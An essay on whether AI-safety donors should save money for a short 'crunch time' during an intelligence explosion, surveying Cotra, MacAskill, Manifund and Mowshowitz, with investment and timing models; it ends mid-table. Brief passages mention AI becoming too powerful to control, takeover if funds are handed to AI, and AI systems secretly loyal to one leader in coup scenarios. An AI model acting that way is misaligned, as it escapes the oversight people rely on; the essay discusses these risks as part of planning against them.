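# Saving Donations for a Critical Period Before Transformative AI

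## What does saving donations for AI crunch time mean?

Some donors who want advanced artificial intelligence to turn out well plan to save part of their donations for crunch time, a possibly short period when AI automates much of AI research and people may still be able to influence the outcome. They call this period the window for short, and the money they save for it is a reserve. They are betting that a dollar will achieve more in the window than it does now.

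A donor with $100,000 for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, could give the whole sum this year to a research group, which would spend most of it on salaries. Or she could put it in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives her the tax deduction immediately and lets her recommend grants to charities later. The money would stay invested until she believed AI crunch time had begun. She would then try to spend all of it within months, when it could buy different things than it can this year.

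Her choice depends on a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, uses "AI timelines" to mean how long it will be before AI has truly transformative effects, and a person's timelines are their probabilities for when that will happen. Forecasters often give probabilities for a narrower milestone, the full automation of AI research and development (R&D). *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a Redwood Research post about software engineering by AI, puts the chance of reaching that milestone by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, found full automation imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but saw a real chance of a slower path lasting until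 the mid-2030s. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) On these views, the donor might wait anywhere from a year to a decade.

The window could be short if there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Better systems would do this research faster, producing still better systems. But each further improvement also tends to be harder to find, which could stop the acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that, based on the available evidence, the feedback could be strong enough to overcome this difficulty.

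### Cotra's account of crunch time

Ajeya Cotra described crunch time at length in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. Cotra was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now named Coefficient Giving, and had led its technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024.

She ties the start of crunch time to the automation of AI R&D but gives two different thresholds. In one passage, an alarm sounds because AI has "fully or almost fully automated R&D" at the leading company. In another, she says that early in crunch time, AIs are "just starting to automate a lot of AI R&D".

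In a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages in the automation of AI research. It reaches "adequacy" when AI systems could make some progress without humans, however slowly, and "parity" when removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the people would. Full automation comes somewhat after parity, when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Cotra expects adequacy within the next couple of years and thinks parity could follow a couple of years later. A donor who starts spending around adequacy could therefore be two years or more ahead of one who waits for full automation, which is longer than the whole of crunch time on Cotra's default estimate.

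That default is about 12 months, although she also speaks of six or 18, and once of windows as long as six years. In her account, crunch time ends when AI has become too powerful to control, after which new money can no longer affect the outcome. If clear warning signs appeared, she would want society to stretch the transition to at least ten times its default length. She also doesn't assume that the window will exist. If AI went from some threshold of generality to extreme superintelligence within days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late. Her plan needs a period that people can see coming and that lasts at least six months or a year.

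Cotra wants AI labour redirected during this period from making AI stronger towards protection. AI labour here means research or other work that AI systems do and that customers pay for as computing time or model access. Wiblin, who was interviewing her, suggested that Open Philanthropy's best move might therefore be to have billions of dollars waiting and to pay them out extremely fast. Cotra agreed that most of the funder's money might eventually go to AI labour, but she said that nobody should wait for crunch time before doing anything, and she wanted spending on AI labour to rise as the systems became more useful. Her view supports holding a reserve while also increasing current spending, but gives little support to a donor who stops giving altogether.

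### Just before, or during?

Proposals to save donations for AI crunch time differ on when that period is. Some mean the last stretch before transformative AI arrives. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) allows for a "fire alarm", a signal, while donors still have time to spend, that transformative AI is close. The funder in the paper then spends its remaining money on last-minute research and influence before AGI appears. Cotra means the intelligence explosion itself, when AI systems are already doing much of the research and donors can pay for AI labor.

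These are different plans for the donor with $100,000. If she spends just before transformative AI, she can pay people even if no AI system can do useful safety research yet, but she has to act on a forecast. If she spends during the explosion, she can respond to something already under way, but the AI systems have to be good at the work she wants done, and someone has to be willing to sell her access. Cotra describes an unlucky case in which AIs become superb at AI R&D but remain poor at everything else. In that case, a reserve meant for AI labour would have little to buy, but she could still spend one meant for human researchers.

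The two periods can overlap. An AI that automates most AI research might already count as transformative, or it might count only after the acceleration has spread through the economy. Donors who say they are saving for "just before AGI" may therefore be planning for the same months as Cotra, or for a year or more earlier.

### How a reserve differs from other money held back

A crunch-time reserve has a purpose and a condition for release, and its owner intends to spend all of it. A lot of invested charitable money doesn't fit this description. A foundation that spends only its investment returns can keep its capital constant indefinitely, which Cook and Corlouer take as the default policy against which they compare others. A family may also save because it hasn't yet decided what to support.

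An emergency fund also has a condition for release, but it responds to unexpected shocks and usually keeps existing work going. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people had been promised grants that the FTX Foundation would not fully pay, or feared they would have to return money. Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for proposals, and Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, having never made one before. Those grants helped people continue work they had already planned, whereas money saved for crunch time would mostly have to start new work, at a time the donor had expected for years.

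A crunch-time reserve is easy to confuse with patient philanthropy, its closest relative, because both involve investing now and giving later. A patient donor cares almost as much about benefits in the far future as about benefits today, so investment returns can make waiting attractive for a very long time. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models funders who pay for the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest settings, the more patient funders spend nothing early on and the less patient spend nothing later. Trammell found that in a variety of circumstances, patient funders invest everything they have for long periods. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) describes foundations that might invest for a century or more before giving.

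A reserve for crunch time has a horizon of years. Its donors hope to gain mainly by spending during crunch time, when a dollar might buy more than usual, and less from compounding. A patient philanthropist who misses one good opportunity can keep investing and look for another, whereas a donor with a crunch-time reserve expects the opportunity to close for good. Evidence for one strategy doesn't easily carry over to the other. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

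### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning behind saving donations for AI crunch time predates the phrase. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when a given amount of work against existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) is most valuable. He wrote mainly about labour and treated money as one of the things it can produce.

Ord's reason for doing the work later is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

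But Ord also gave four reasons to act early. Changing course sooner does more good because less effort goes in the wrong direction. Training people or improving an organisation benefits all the years of work that follow. Early work can also lead to more work later, and Ord suggested that an hour of movement building might produce a hundred hours of it. Finally, some research has serial depth, meaning that one stage must finish before the next can begin, so extra money at the end cannot fully replace earlier years of work. He therefore favoured setting direction and building capacity early, and leaving most direct work until the problem could be seen clearly.

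Money fits this scheme well because its owner can direct it to whatever the last important steps turn out to be, which is close to the argument for a reserve. Ord nonetheless thought it obvious that nobody should hoard research labour "or other resources" until the last possible year, even though he expected to have much more time. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, and he estimated that investing a sum in the ordinary way for two or three decades could double the labour it would buy. Both of his reasons for holding money are weaker for a donor who expects the window in 2028 than they were for his readers, because her investments have little time to grow and she can already study systems that resemble the ones she is worried about.

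In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt answered Ord by arguing that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work sooner and to work on risks that might come early. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive, and later risks will probably attract more people. Each extra unit of work or dollar spent in the same period also tends to achieve less than the one before.

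He made this precise by comparing AI that arrives within 20 years (S, for soon) with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years out (L, for later). When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he suggested, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources devoted to it. The value of one more unit is then proportional to 1 divided by that total. The value of work on S relative to work on L comes out as

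v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will prove (Ord's nearsightedness) and r is the total work each problem will receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work aimed at early AI was thus about three times as valuable, even though early AI seemed much less likely. A second model, in which work today attracts more work tomorrow, gave 0.66 and so favoured the later problem. With at most eight guesses behind any one number, the results show mainly that neither problem dwarfs the other.

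Cotton-Barratt was comparing work aimed at different AI arrival dates, but a reserve isn't tied to one date. The donor can spend it in 2028 or in 2035, whenever the critical period seems to have begun, so it partly protects against both early and late AI. His argument still applies in two cases. If AI arrives before she notices that the period has begun, her money will have had no effect, and if many others have also saved, each of her dollars will add less.

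Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the plainest suggestion to save, which he reached by doubting that AI risk was urgent. In August 2017, in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he argued that the main reason for society to worry already was "foom", a local explosion in which one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world within hours to months. He thought that unlikely. In a follow-up, Overcoming Bias' *An Outside View of AI Control*, he considered a world without foom and suggested that people tempted to fund research on AI control could instead improve society's general institutions for keeping control of things, or "save more now to grow resources to be used later", when people would understand more. In June 2022, in Overcoming Bias' *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he repeated that money invested now would pay for far more analysis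 later.

Hanson's advice rests on different premises from the crunch-time proposal. He assumed gradual progress, and in the follow-up he put AI several centuries away unless people first learned to emulate human brains in software. That is closer to patient philanthropy and hard to reconcile with forecasts like Wiblin's. *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a 2019 interview, records his view that concrete signs of trouble will appear before it is too late. Donors who save for crunch time also expect warning, but they reject his slow timetable. Their plan requires progress to accelerate fast enough to make the window special but slowly enough for donors to react, which rules out most of the range Hanson gave for foom.

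### What a reserve needs in order to pay off

The $100,000 has to grow, or at least keep its value, until the critical period. At 5% a year after inflation, it becomes about $110,000 in two years and about $163,000 in ten. If the period is near, growth alone therefore gives the donor little reason to wait. Most of the gain has to come from money achieving more during the critical period, enough to make up for the research and training it could have funded earlier.

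The window also has to come, and she has to recognise it before it is nearly over. She then has to act quickly, because a grant that takes four months to reach a working project uses up a third of a 12-month window.

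## Why might a donor wait, and why do others say to spend now?

In July 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that large donors should keep most of their money invested until an intelligence explosion has begun. MacAskill is a senior research fellow at Forethought, a small nonprofit that studies how to prepare for very fast AI progress, and he was speaking with his colleague Tom Davidson on its podcast. Forethought describes the episode, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, as an informal conversation about early-stage research. Critics responded within weeks. Manifund, a charity that runs a platform for funding projects, argued in August that large donors should give six to ten times as much before 2030 as MacAskill suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers".

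Donors have long disagreed about when to give. *Timing of philanthropy*, a list of posts on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, includes Paul Christiano's "The best reason to give later" and Peter Wildeford's "Giving now currently seems to beat giving later", which appeared four days apart in June 2013. MacAskill makes the familiar point that investments grow, and he also expects money to buy much more once AI can do the work.

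### The case for waiting

MacAskill thinks a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect very high investment returns, plausibly growing her money by 10 to 100 times. He adds that financial markets don't seem to have priced this in.

He also rejects the idea that donors must spend everything before AGI arrives, and thinks most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion. This supports his claim about returns, because AI companies would probably gain much of their value during the explosion, and a donor who sold beforehand would miss it. But this timing makes Cotra's plan harder to follow, because a donor who sells at the start of the window, when there is most time left to affect the outcome, also misses much of the growth.

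Limits on hiring are another reason to wait. A research group that receives ten times its usual budget can't find, train and manage ten times as many good people within a year. If AI systems could fully replace human workers, the group could buy more labour instead, and MacAskill expects this bottleneck to disappear. AI that only makes existing staff faster wouldn't remove it, because as long as a few experienced people have to choose the projects and check the results, the group can grow only as fast as they can supervise.

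Finally, MacAskill expects that when thinking becomes cheap, goods that consist mostly of thinking will become cheap too, compared with things like land or laboratory space. Large institutions will be slow to notice, so anyone who adapts faster will for a time find what he calls "crazy philanthropic bargains." He also thinks the patent system would then stop making sense. One likely reason is that patents reward costly invention with a long monopoly, which is a poor deal for the public if invention costs very little.

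He and Davidson also discussed reasons to doubt the case for waiting. New donors might crowd out the money of those who waited. Overspending might attract grifters or distort the field, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities for philanthropy. A donor's values might change while she saves, so they considered ways to commit her in advance, such as irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation.

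MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably in large part because of diminishing returns. A donor who tried to give away $10 billion this year would soon run out of excellent projects and start funding mediocre ones. A donor with $100,000 can give it all to the best project she knows without giving more than it can use well. She would also struggle to earn the returns he describes, since specialist AI hedge funds are hard to enter without being very wealthy. But if large donors have already funded every strong project, she gains from giving now only if she can find good work that is too small or obscure for them.

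### Could the money grow tenfold?

The argument depends heavily on the expected return. Some donors think it is reasonable to expect 50 to 100% a year from investments chosen because AI will transform the economy. Others assume about 5% a year after inflation, roughly the stock market's long-run average. Here is what $100,000 would become at each rate.

| Annual return | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
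|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $116,000 | $128,000 | $163,000 |
| 50% | $338,000 | $759,000 | $5.8 million |
| 100% | $800,000 | $3.2 million | $102 million |

A donor would need investment returns of about 58% a year to achieve even a tenfold gain, the bottom of MacAskill's range, in five years. At 5% a year, the same gain would take 47 years.

The recent record of hedge funds that bet on AI is weak evidence for the high figures, though supporters cite it first. Other investors can see the same record, so if it makes a fund's holdings look attractive, their prices should already have risen. Stocks that do unusually well for three to five years have tended to trail the market afterwards, and funds that beat the market tend to fall back towards average. The long-run return of the whole market is a better basis for extrapolating from history. A donor who expects more than that needs a reason to think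 prices are still too low.

Supporters of waiting have a reason to think AI investments could bring high returns. By one rough estimate, AI, robotics, semiconductors and their suppliers make up about 3% of the world's capital. If their share rose to nearly all of it after an intelligence explosion, their total value would rise about thirtyfold, or about 40% a year over ten years, even if the world's capital did not grow. But an industry's total value can grow much faster than the wealth of its early shareholders, because companies issue new shares to pay for data centres and factories, and firms that nobody can invest in yet may take much of the market. A donor's investment would grow thirtyfold only if the companies she chose grew that much without diluting her stake.

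The same dispute came up in the comments under Manifund's reply. One reader objected that if outsized returns were so easy to earn, everyone in MacAskill's position should found a competitor to Jane Street, a highly profitable trading firm. Someone answered that this took no unusual skill, because Anthropic, the chip companies Nvidia and Micron, and AI-focused funds such as Situational Awareness and VARA had done very well over the last couple of years and were obvious investments to people who took AGI seriously. The reader agreed that they were great investments, and held as much exposure to the sector as possible, but thought that treating high returns as known in advance was quite different.

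A made-up example shows how much MacAskill's argument depends on the market being wrong. Suppose an AI company's shares will rise tenfold if an intelligence explosion comes within a few years and lose half their value if it doesn't, and that investors accept an average gain of 10% over the period. Today's price then implies that investors put the chance of an explosion at about 6%. If they put it at 30%, the shares would already cost about three times as much, and would rise only about 3.3-fold in an explosion. So a tenfold gain is available only while most investors consider an explosion unlikely.

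A donor might hold such shares even if she agrees with the market, because they pay out if the window comes, which is when she wants her reserve to be large. In the example, the explosion has a 6% chance of coming, and she would have ten times her money if it came and half of it otherwise. That might suit a donor who cares only about the window, but it would be a bad trade for one who also wants to fund good work if AI progress stalls.

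AI shares also carry more ordinary risks. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that forecasts of new giving by people who became rich from AI depend on the valuations of "two specific and potentially volatile companies". A reserve invested in the same firms would rise and fall with them. If the critical period began just after a crash, the donor would have to sell at low prices.

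A tenfold return is therefore possible, but she shouldn't plan on it. With two years to go, even a 50% annual return would only slightly more than double her money.

### How much to give before 2030

MacAskill doesn't want donors to stop giving. He divides their options into three kinds: funding what they would have funded anyway, investing to give more in the coming years, and spending now on things that will let them give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes him as saying that "things in that third category will often actually look the best". For example, a donor might pay a few people to work out in detail which safety research AI systems could take over and how to check the results, so that larger sums could follow quickly.

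Forethought had also shown Manifund a draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give about 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thought 30 to 50% was closer to right. For a donor with $10 billion, MacAskill's estimate means giving $500 million, or about $150 million a year from August 2026. Manifund's means giving between $3 billion and $5 billion, or roughly $900 million to $1.5 billion a year. Under either estimate, the donor would keep at least half of its money in reserve at the start of 2030, so the disagreement is over the size of the reserve.

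The 5% figure fits badly with short timelines. If the window opens in 2028 and lasts a year, a donor who has given away only 5% by the end of 2029 will have missed it. The plan makes sense if the donor expects the explosion later, expects it to last much longer than Cotra does, or treats the plan as a default to abandon as soon as the explosion begins.

The two figures differ partly because of different views about what money can buy today. MacAskill said donors should take the good opportunities they can see now, which he estimated at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund thought donors could find far more. Its main example was politics. Campaigns will spend about $20 billion on the 2026 US elections and probably much more in 2028, and having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion seems extremely valuable. Manifund also suggested giving $100 million to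 its own regranting programme, which lets individuals choose grants, or buying Hampshire College, a small college in Massachusetts.

These examples show that spending a lot of money is easy, which MacAskill hadn't denied, but not that the money would do much good. When campaigns already spend $20 billion, another $100 million may change very little, and Manifund gave no estimate of what it would achieve. US law also bars charities from supporting candidates, so money in a donor-advised fund couldn't go to campaigns. Manifund would also benefit from the second suggestion. A stronger case for Manifund's 30 to 50% would need a list of projects that could absorb a billion dollars a year, with some reason to expect good results from each.

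Manifund's better argument is that MacAskill's first and third kinds of spending are "quite similar". A grant to a young research group pays for this year's papers, and it also trains people who could direct a much larger programme in 2029. If most ordinary grants have this second effect, MacAskill's own preference for preparation becomes a reason to give more now. But the overlap is only partial, because a group that uses its existing staff to run one more evaluation of a current model may be no better prepared to use $50 million during the window. To tell which kind of spending a grant supports, a donor could ask the grantee what the grant would enable it to do with ten times the money two years from now.

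### What early money does for later money

According to Manifund, new organisations need calendar time as well as money. They have to work out what to do, find out whether anyone wants it, and build trust among their staff and legitimacy outside. Donors also learn slowly, and giving more now would provide more results to learn from when making later choices. Manifund doubted that anyone can quickly move from small donations to huge ones and still give well. It named the billionaire MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who had increased her giving that quickly, but it offered no evidence about how well her grants had worked, so the example adds little to the argument.

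MacAskill shares the underlying worry. He told Davidson that his whole line of reasoning might fail if philanthropy can grow well only through a long series of real-world lessons, each building on the last, that no amount of thinking by AI could speed up. Ord described a similar serial depth in research. For example, an AI system could quickly read every past grant report, but it would still have to wait to learn whether a new grant produces a well-run organisation.

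Learning late which grants work would do less harm to a donor's plans if she meant her reserve for research that AI can carry out and check by computer than if she meant it for work that depends on people and institutions. Someone choosing among mathematical research projects might get an answer in days, because AI systems could do the research and check the proofs. A donor funding a group that advises governments might wait a year to learn whether officials trust it.

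Physical work has similar limits. In the comments on the EA Forum copy of the Manifund reply, a user named Denkenberger mentioned growing plants under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. Crops take a season to grow regardless of budget. Denkenberger also thought the risks of nuclear war and pandemics would be much higher close to AGI, so society should build resilience well beforehand. A reserve released at the start of a 12-month window would arrive too late for much of this.

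Donors would also need practice to find the bargains MacAskill hopes for. They would have to adapt faster than large institutions, and a donor who has made few grants since 2026 may be just as slow. She would have to judge unfamiliar projects, many of them run largely by AI systems, while prices changed from month to month. If MacAskill is right about the bargains, she has a good reason to keep making grants in the meantime, even small ones, and to try paying for AI labour before she depends on it.

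Giving quickly is risky both now and in the critical period. In *Monthly Roundup 44* (2026), Mowshowitz worried about the tens of billions of dollars that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to donate. He expected that many of them, with little time to think, would turn to whichever advisers were already available, and he feared that predators would take some of the rest. He described the FTX Foundation's approach before the 2022 collapse as close to an open invitation to grifters. He thought the dangers were especially severe in AI safety, where money can easily fund work that wastes time or makes things worse. These concerns weaken the case for giving very large sums this year. They are an even stronger objection to releasing everything within a few months, when nobody would have time to check.

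### Would the money come too late?

Manifund also objected to MacAskill's suggestion that a donor might eventually "offload" the running of a foundation to an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what people want. To Manifund, waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounded like letting AI take over. It preferred to spend money and expand the beneficial use of AI while people still have power and some control over AI.

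A donor whose main concern is alignment could safely hand her foundation to an AI only if the problem she had saved for were already largely solved. Otherwise, she would be giving money and authority to a system she had good reason to distrust. This objection is weaker against Cotra's version, in which people pay AI systems for specific work and check the results. It is also weaker against spending on other problems, such as defence against engineered diseases, where a donor can test a vaccine or an air filter without trusting the AI that designed it.

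MacAskill's earlier work gives some support to his critics. In March 2025, he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could drive a century of technological progress within a few years and force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. In the summary on Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, they add that people can't always leave these challenges to future AI systems, and suggest things to do today. A donor could still hold back most of a large fortune if preparation is cheap, but their argument implies that some spending can't wait, whatever the return on investments.

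Mowshowitz made a broader objection in *AI #181*, the August 2026 issue of his newsletter. He wrote that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as fast as possible to make it go well. Money that arrives later will have far less impact, he argued, because by then either humanity will have died out or otherwise lost, or things will be going well, in which case funding will be abundant and "the points of highest leverage will be gone".

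Mowshowitz's argument leaves out the period that Cotra and MacAskill have in mind, when the explosion has begun and nobody knows how it will end. If that period lasts a year and money can still affect the outcome, neither half of his argument applies to a donor who spends during it. He didn't explain why no such period would exist. His objection is much stronger against a donor who moves slowly. If she recognises the period six months late and then takes four months to make grants, her money may arrive after the important decisions. He also has a point about early decisions. A company's choice of safety methods in 2027 might shape every system it builds during the explosion, and a donor who waits until 2028 to spend can't pay for anyone to influence that choice.

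Mowshowitz accepts that donors may hedge against different possible futures. He objects more strongly to investing the money in AI in the meantime, because this could speed up the AI development that worries them. The effect depends on what they buy. Joining a private company's funding round gives it cash for chips and staff, whereas buying existing Nvidia shares pays the previous owner and helps Nvidia only indirectly, by slightly raising its share price and so making it a little easier to raise money. Either way, the effect would be negligible for a donor with $100,000 but might not be for one with billions, particularly if she invested in the companies whose systems she hoped to make safer.

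### Why people who expect the same explosion disagree

Both sides accept that an intelligence explosion could come soon. Carol N, who wrote the Manifund reply, suggested in a comment on 17 August that MacAskill and Mowshowitz differ partly over what a good outcome would be. MacAskill thinks that even if humanity survives, the possible futures vary enormously in value, so aiming for the best of them could matter more than preventing extinction. Carol N called this the "narrow target" view because it holds that only a small share of possible futures would come close to the best.

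In an invented example, extinction scores 0 and the best possible future scores 100. One donor believes that almost any future in which humanity survives would score close to 100. For her, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about 1 point, and surviving futures leave little room for improvement. Another donor believes that a typical surviving future would score only 10. For him, the same increase is worth 0.1 points, while shifting one percentage point of probability from a typical surviving future to the best one is worth 0.9. If the two changes are equally hard to achieve, he should spend on the second.

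The first donor has to act before the catastrophe she fears, so a reserve could be useless if that catastrophe comes early in the explosion. The second donor is less worried about catastrophe. Carol N thought that ways to influence the long-term course of events might also become clearer during the explosion. By then, people may be deciding who can claim resources in space, or what they owe to digital beings that might have moral status. A donor in 2026 can only guess at the form those decisions will take. MacAskill's interest in using AI researchers to advance population ethics and social choice theory (the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences) makes more sense on this view, since that research could help people choose among futures that they would all survive.

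Carol N's explanation fits Denkenberger's complaint that MacAskill hardly talked about risk in the podcast. It also fits *Better Futures*, an essay series that Forethought published in August 2025. In the series, MacAskill explored how to improve the futures in which humanity survives, as a complement to avoiding catastrophe.

Even so, a donor who holds the narrow-target view can't assume that the decisions he cares about will come late. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in April 2025 that a small group or a single person could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Humanity might survive such a coup and still lose most of the value of its future. The safeguards they proposed include rules against misuse, audits to detect AI systems secretly loyal to one leader, and a requirement that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers. Legislators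 and companies would need to put these in place before anyone had the means to attempt a coup, so a donor would have to fund much of the work before the critical period began.

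## How much do formal models say to hold back?

Formal models can't settle the dispute between MacAskill and his critics, but they show how the disputed quantities combine. The simplest model is a single multiplication. The models also show why a donor with $100,000 and a funder with $10 billion could agree on every number and still reasonably act differently.

### The break-even condition

Let the good that one dollar does today count as 1. Holding that dollar for the window does more good on average if

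G × m × q × f > 1

The donor has to estimate all four factors:

- G is how many times over the reserve has grown, after inflation, when the window opens. If $100,000 has become $300,000, G is 3.
- m is how much good a dollar does in the window compared with a dollar today. The comparison has to count everything today's dollar leads to later, such as the work of a researcher whose training it paid for.
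- q is the chance that the window comes and that she recognises it in time.
- f is the share of the reserve that she manages to spend while it can still affect the outcome.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder's reserve triples, a dollar does twice as much good in the window as it does now, there is a 40% chance that a window occurs and she recognises it, and she can spend half the money in time. Then 3 × 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2, so saving does 20% more good than giving now. If she can spend only a tenth of the money in time, the product falls to 0.24, and giving now does about four times as much good as saving. Cook and Corlouer also guessed that a funder could spend a tenth of the money after a fire alarm. They thought the funder might doubt the alarm, hold assets that are hard to sell, or need too long to complete the transactions.

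Because the factors multiply, a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. At 5% a year for two years, G is only 1.1. If q stays at 0.4 and f at 0.5, a dollar in the window would have to do more than 4.5 times as much good as a dollar today for saving to beat giving now. With the same q and f but tenfold growth, the bottom of the disputed range that MacAskill gave on Forethought's podcast, saving would break even if a dollar did half as much good in the window as it does now.

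The factors also affect each other. G should be the growth she expects if the window comes, which may be well above her average return if she owns AI shares. But that growth would also enrich other donors who own AI shares, and their giving could lower m. If she recognises the window late, she has less time to spend, so f falls.

The condition has no term for money left over if no window comes. In the example, the donor has a 60% chance of missing out, and the formula counts the reserve as worthless in all of those cases. That is correct if the window came and she missed it, but if AI progress stalled, she could still give the money to ordinary projects. Suppose stalled progress accounts for half of the 60%, the reserve has grown by 10% by then, and a dollar does as much good as it does today. This adds 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.33 to the product. The total rises from 1.2 to 1.53 in the favourable case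 and from 0.24 to 0.57 in the unfavourable one, so neither verdict changes. A donor closer to the threshold should include the term because it could change the verdict.

### Why a large funder splits its money

Diminishing returns barely affect a donor with $100,000, so whichever option is better for her first dollar is also better for her last. She should therefore lean towards giving everything now or saving everything. A funder with billions faces diminishing returns whether it gives now or later.

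Suppose the good that a funder does in each period is proportional to its spending raised to the power 0.3, the exponent Cook and Corlouer use for research. Doubling the spending then adds only 23% to the results, and a tenth of the money achieves half as much as all of it. If the funder spends a share x now and holds back the rest, it should choose x to maximise

x^0.3 + qm(fG(1−x))^0.3

Here m multiplies the results at equal spending. If the funder spent $1 billion in each period, it would achieve m times as much in the window as now. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best ratio of reserve to present spending:

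(1−x)/x = [qm(fG)^0.3]^(1/0.7)

With the invented numbers from before, the ratio is 0.865 and the funder should hold back about 46% of its money. Lowering f from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces that to about 30%, whereas the same change moved the small donor from saving everything to saving nothing. The difference comes from the exponent. With an exponent of 0.9, where returns are nearly constant, the large funder's reserve would fall from about 80% to almost zero.

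Cotton-Barratt suggests that value rises with the logarithm of resources, which would make the result even steadier. If returns are logarithmic in both periods, G and f drop out of the calculation, and the best reserve is qm/(1+qm), or 44% here, however slowly the money moves.

A funder with steeply diminishing returns also loses little by getting the share slightly wrong. If it holds back 46% when f is really 0.1, it achieves only about 1% less than with the ideal 30%. Leaving one period with nothing loses much more. If f is 0.5, a funder that spends everything now achieves 35% less than one that splits its money well. But this assumes it is the only funder in both periods. If others will spend heavily in the window anyway, its absence matters far less than the formula implies.

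### Cook and Corlouer's model of a single funder

Cook and Corlouer's model, published in October 2022, replaces the two periods with a continuous schedule. One funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers and safe AI systems that the funder's side controls. Influence means some control over how others develop AI, through personal connections or policy. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive and wants to maximize the chance that it goes well.

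Money grows with investment returns and shrinks with spending. Writing M′ for the yearly change in money M, r for the rate of return, and x_R and x_I for spending on research and influence,

M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

The stock of research R changes according to

R′ = x_R^η_R × R^α_R + λ_R R

Cook and Corlouer set the exponent η_R, which determines how quickly returns to spending diminish, to 0.3. They were unsure about the exponent α_R, which is positive if existing research makes further research cheaper and negative if it makes it more expensive, and chose zero. They set λ_R to −0.03, which means about 3% of the stock of research goes out of date each year.

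The stock of influence I follows a similar equation with one more factor:

I′ = x_I^η_I × I^α_I × c + λ_I I

Returns to influence diminish faster (η_I is 0.2), but having some influence makes it easier to gain more (α_I is 0.3). The factor c falls as competitors try to sway the same companies and officials. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy 2% as much. Influence also loses half its value in about 2.8 years. A funder therefore has reason to buy it early, while it is cheap, but also to buy it late, so that it hasn't faded when AGI arrives.

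The two stocks together determine how prepared the world is:

S = (γR^ρ + (1−γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

They set γ, the weight on research, to 0.6. ρ controls how well one stock can substitute for the other. At ρ = 1, enough research could make up for having no influence, and when ρ is strongly negative, the scarcer stock limits what the two can achieve together. They chose ρ = 0.3 because they thought the problem was mainly technical but impossible to solve without influencing AI developers.

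Preparedness then gives the probability Q that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

Q = 1/(1+e^(−l(S−S0)))

This is an S-shaped logistic curve. S0 is the level of preparedness at which success is as likely as failure, and l sets how steeply the chance of success rises around it. More preparation barely helps far below S0 and helps a great deal near it. Far above S0, the problem is mostly solved. (The formula on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the model, omits the inverse and so gives "probabilities" above 1.)

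Finally, the funder chooses its spending to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and d is a discount rate of 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. A computer searches for the best schedule, though it doesn't always find it.

### What the model recommends

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median AGI dates and three levels of difficulty. Success was "easy" if AGI arriving that year would have had a 25% chance of going well, "medium" at 10%, and "hard" at 4%. The table gives the average share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

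| Difficulty | Median AGI 2030 | Median AGI 2040 | Median AGI 2050 |
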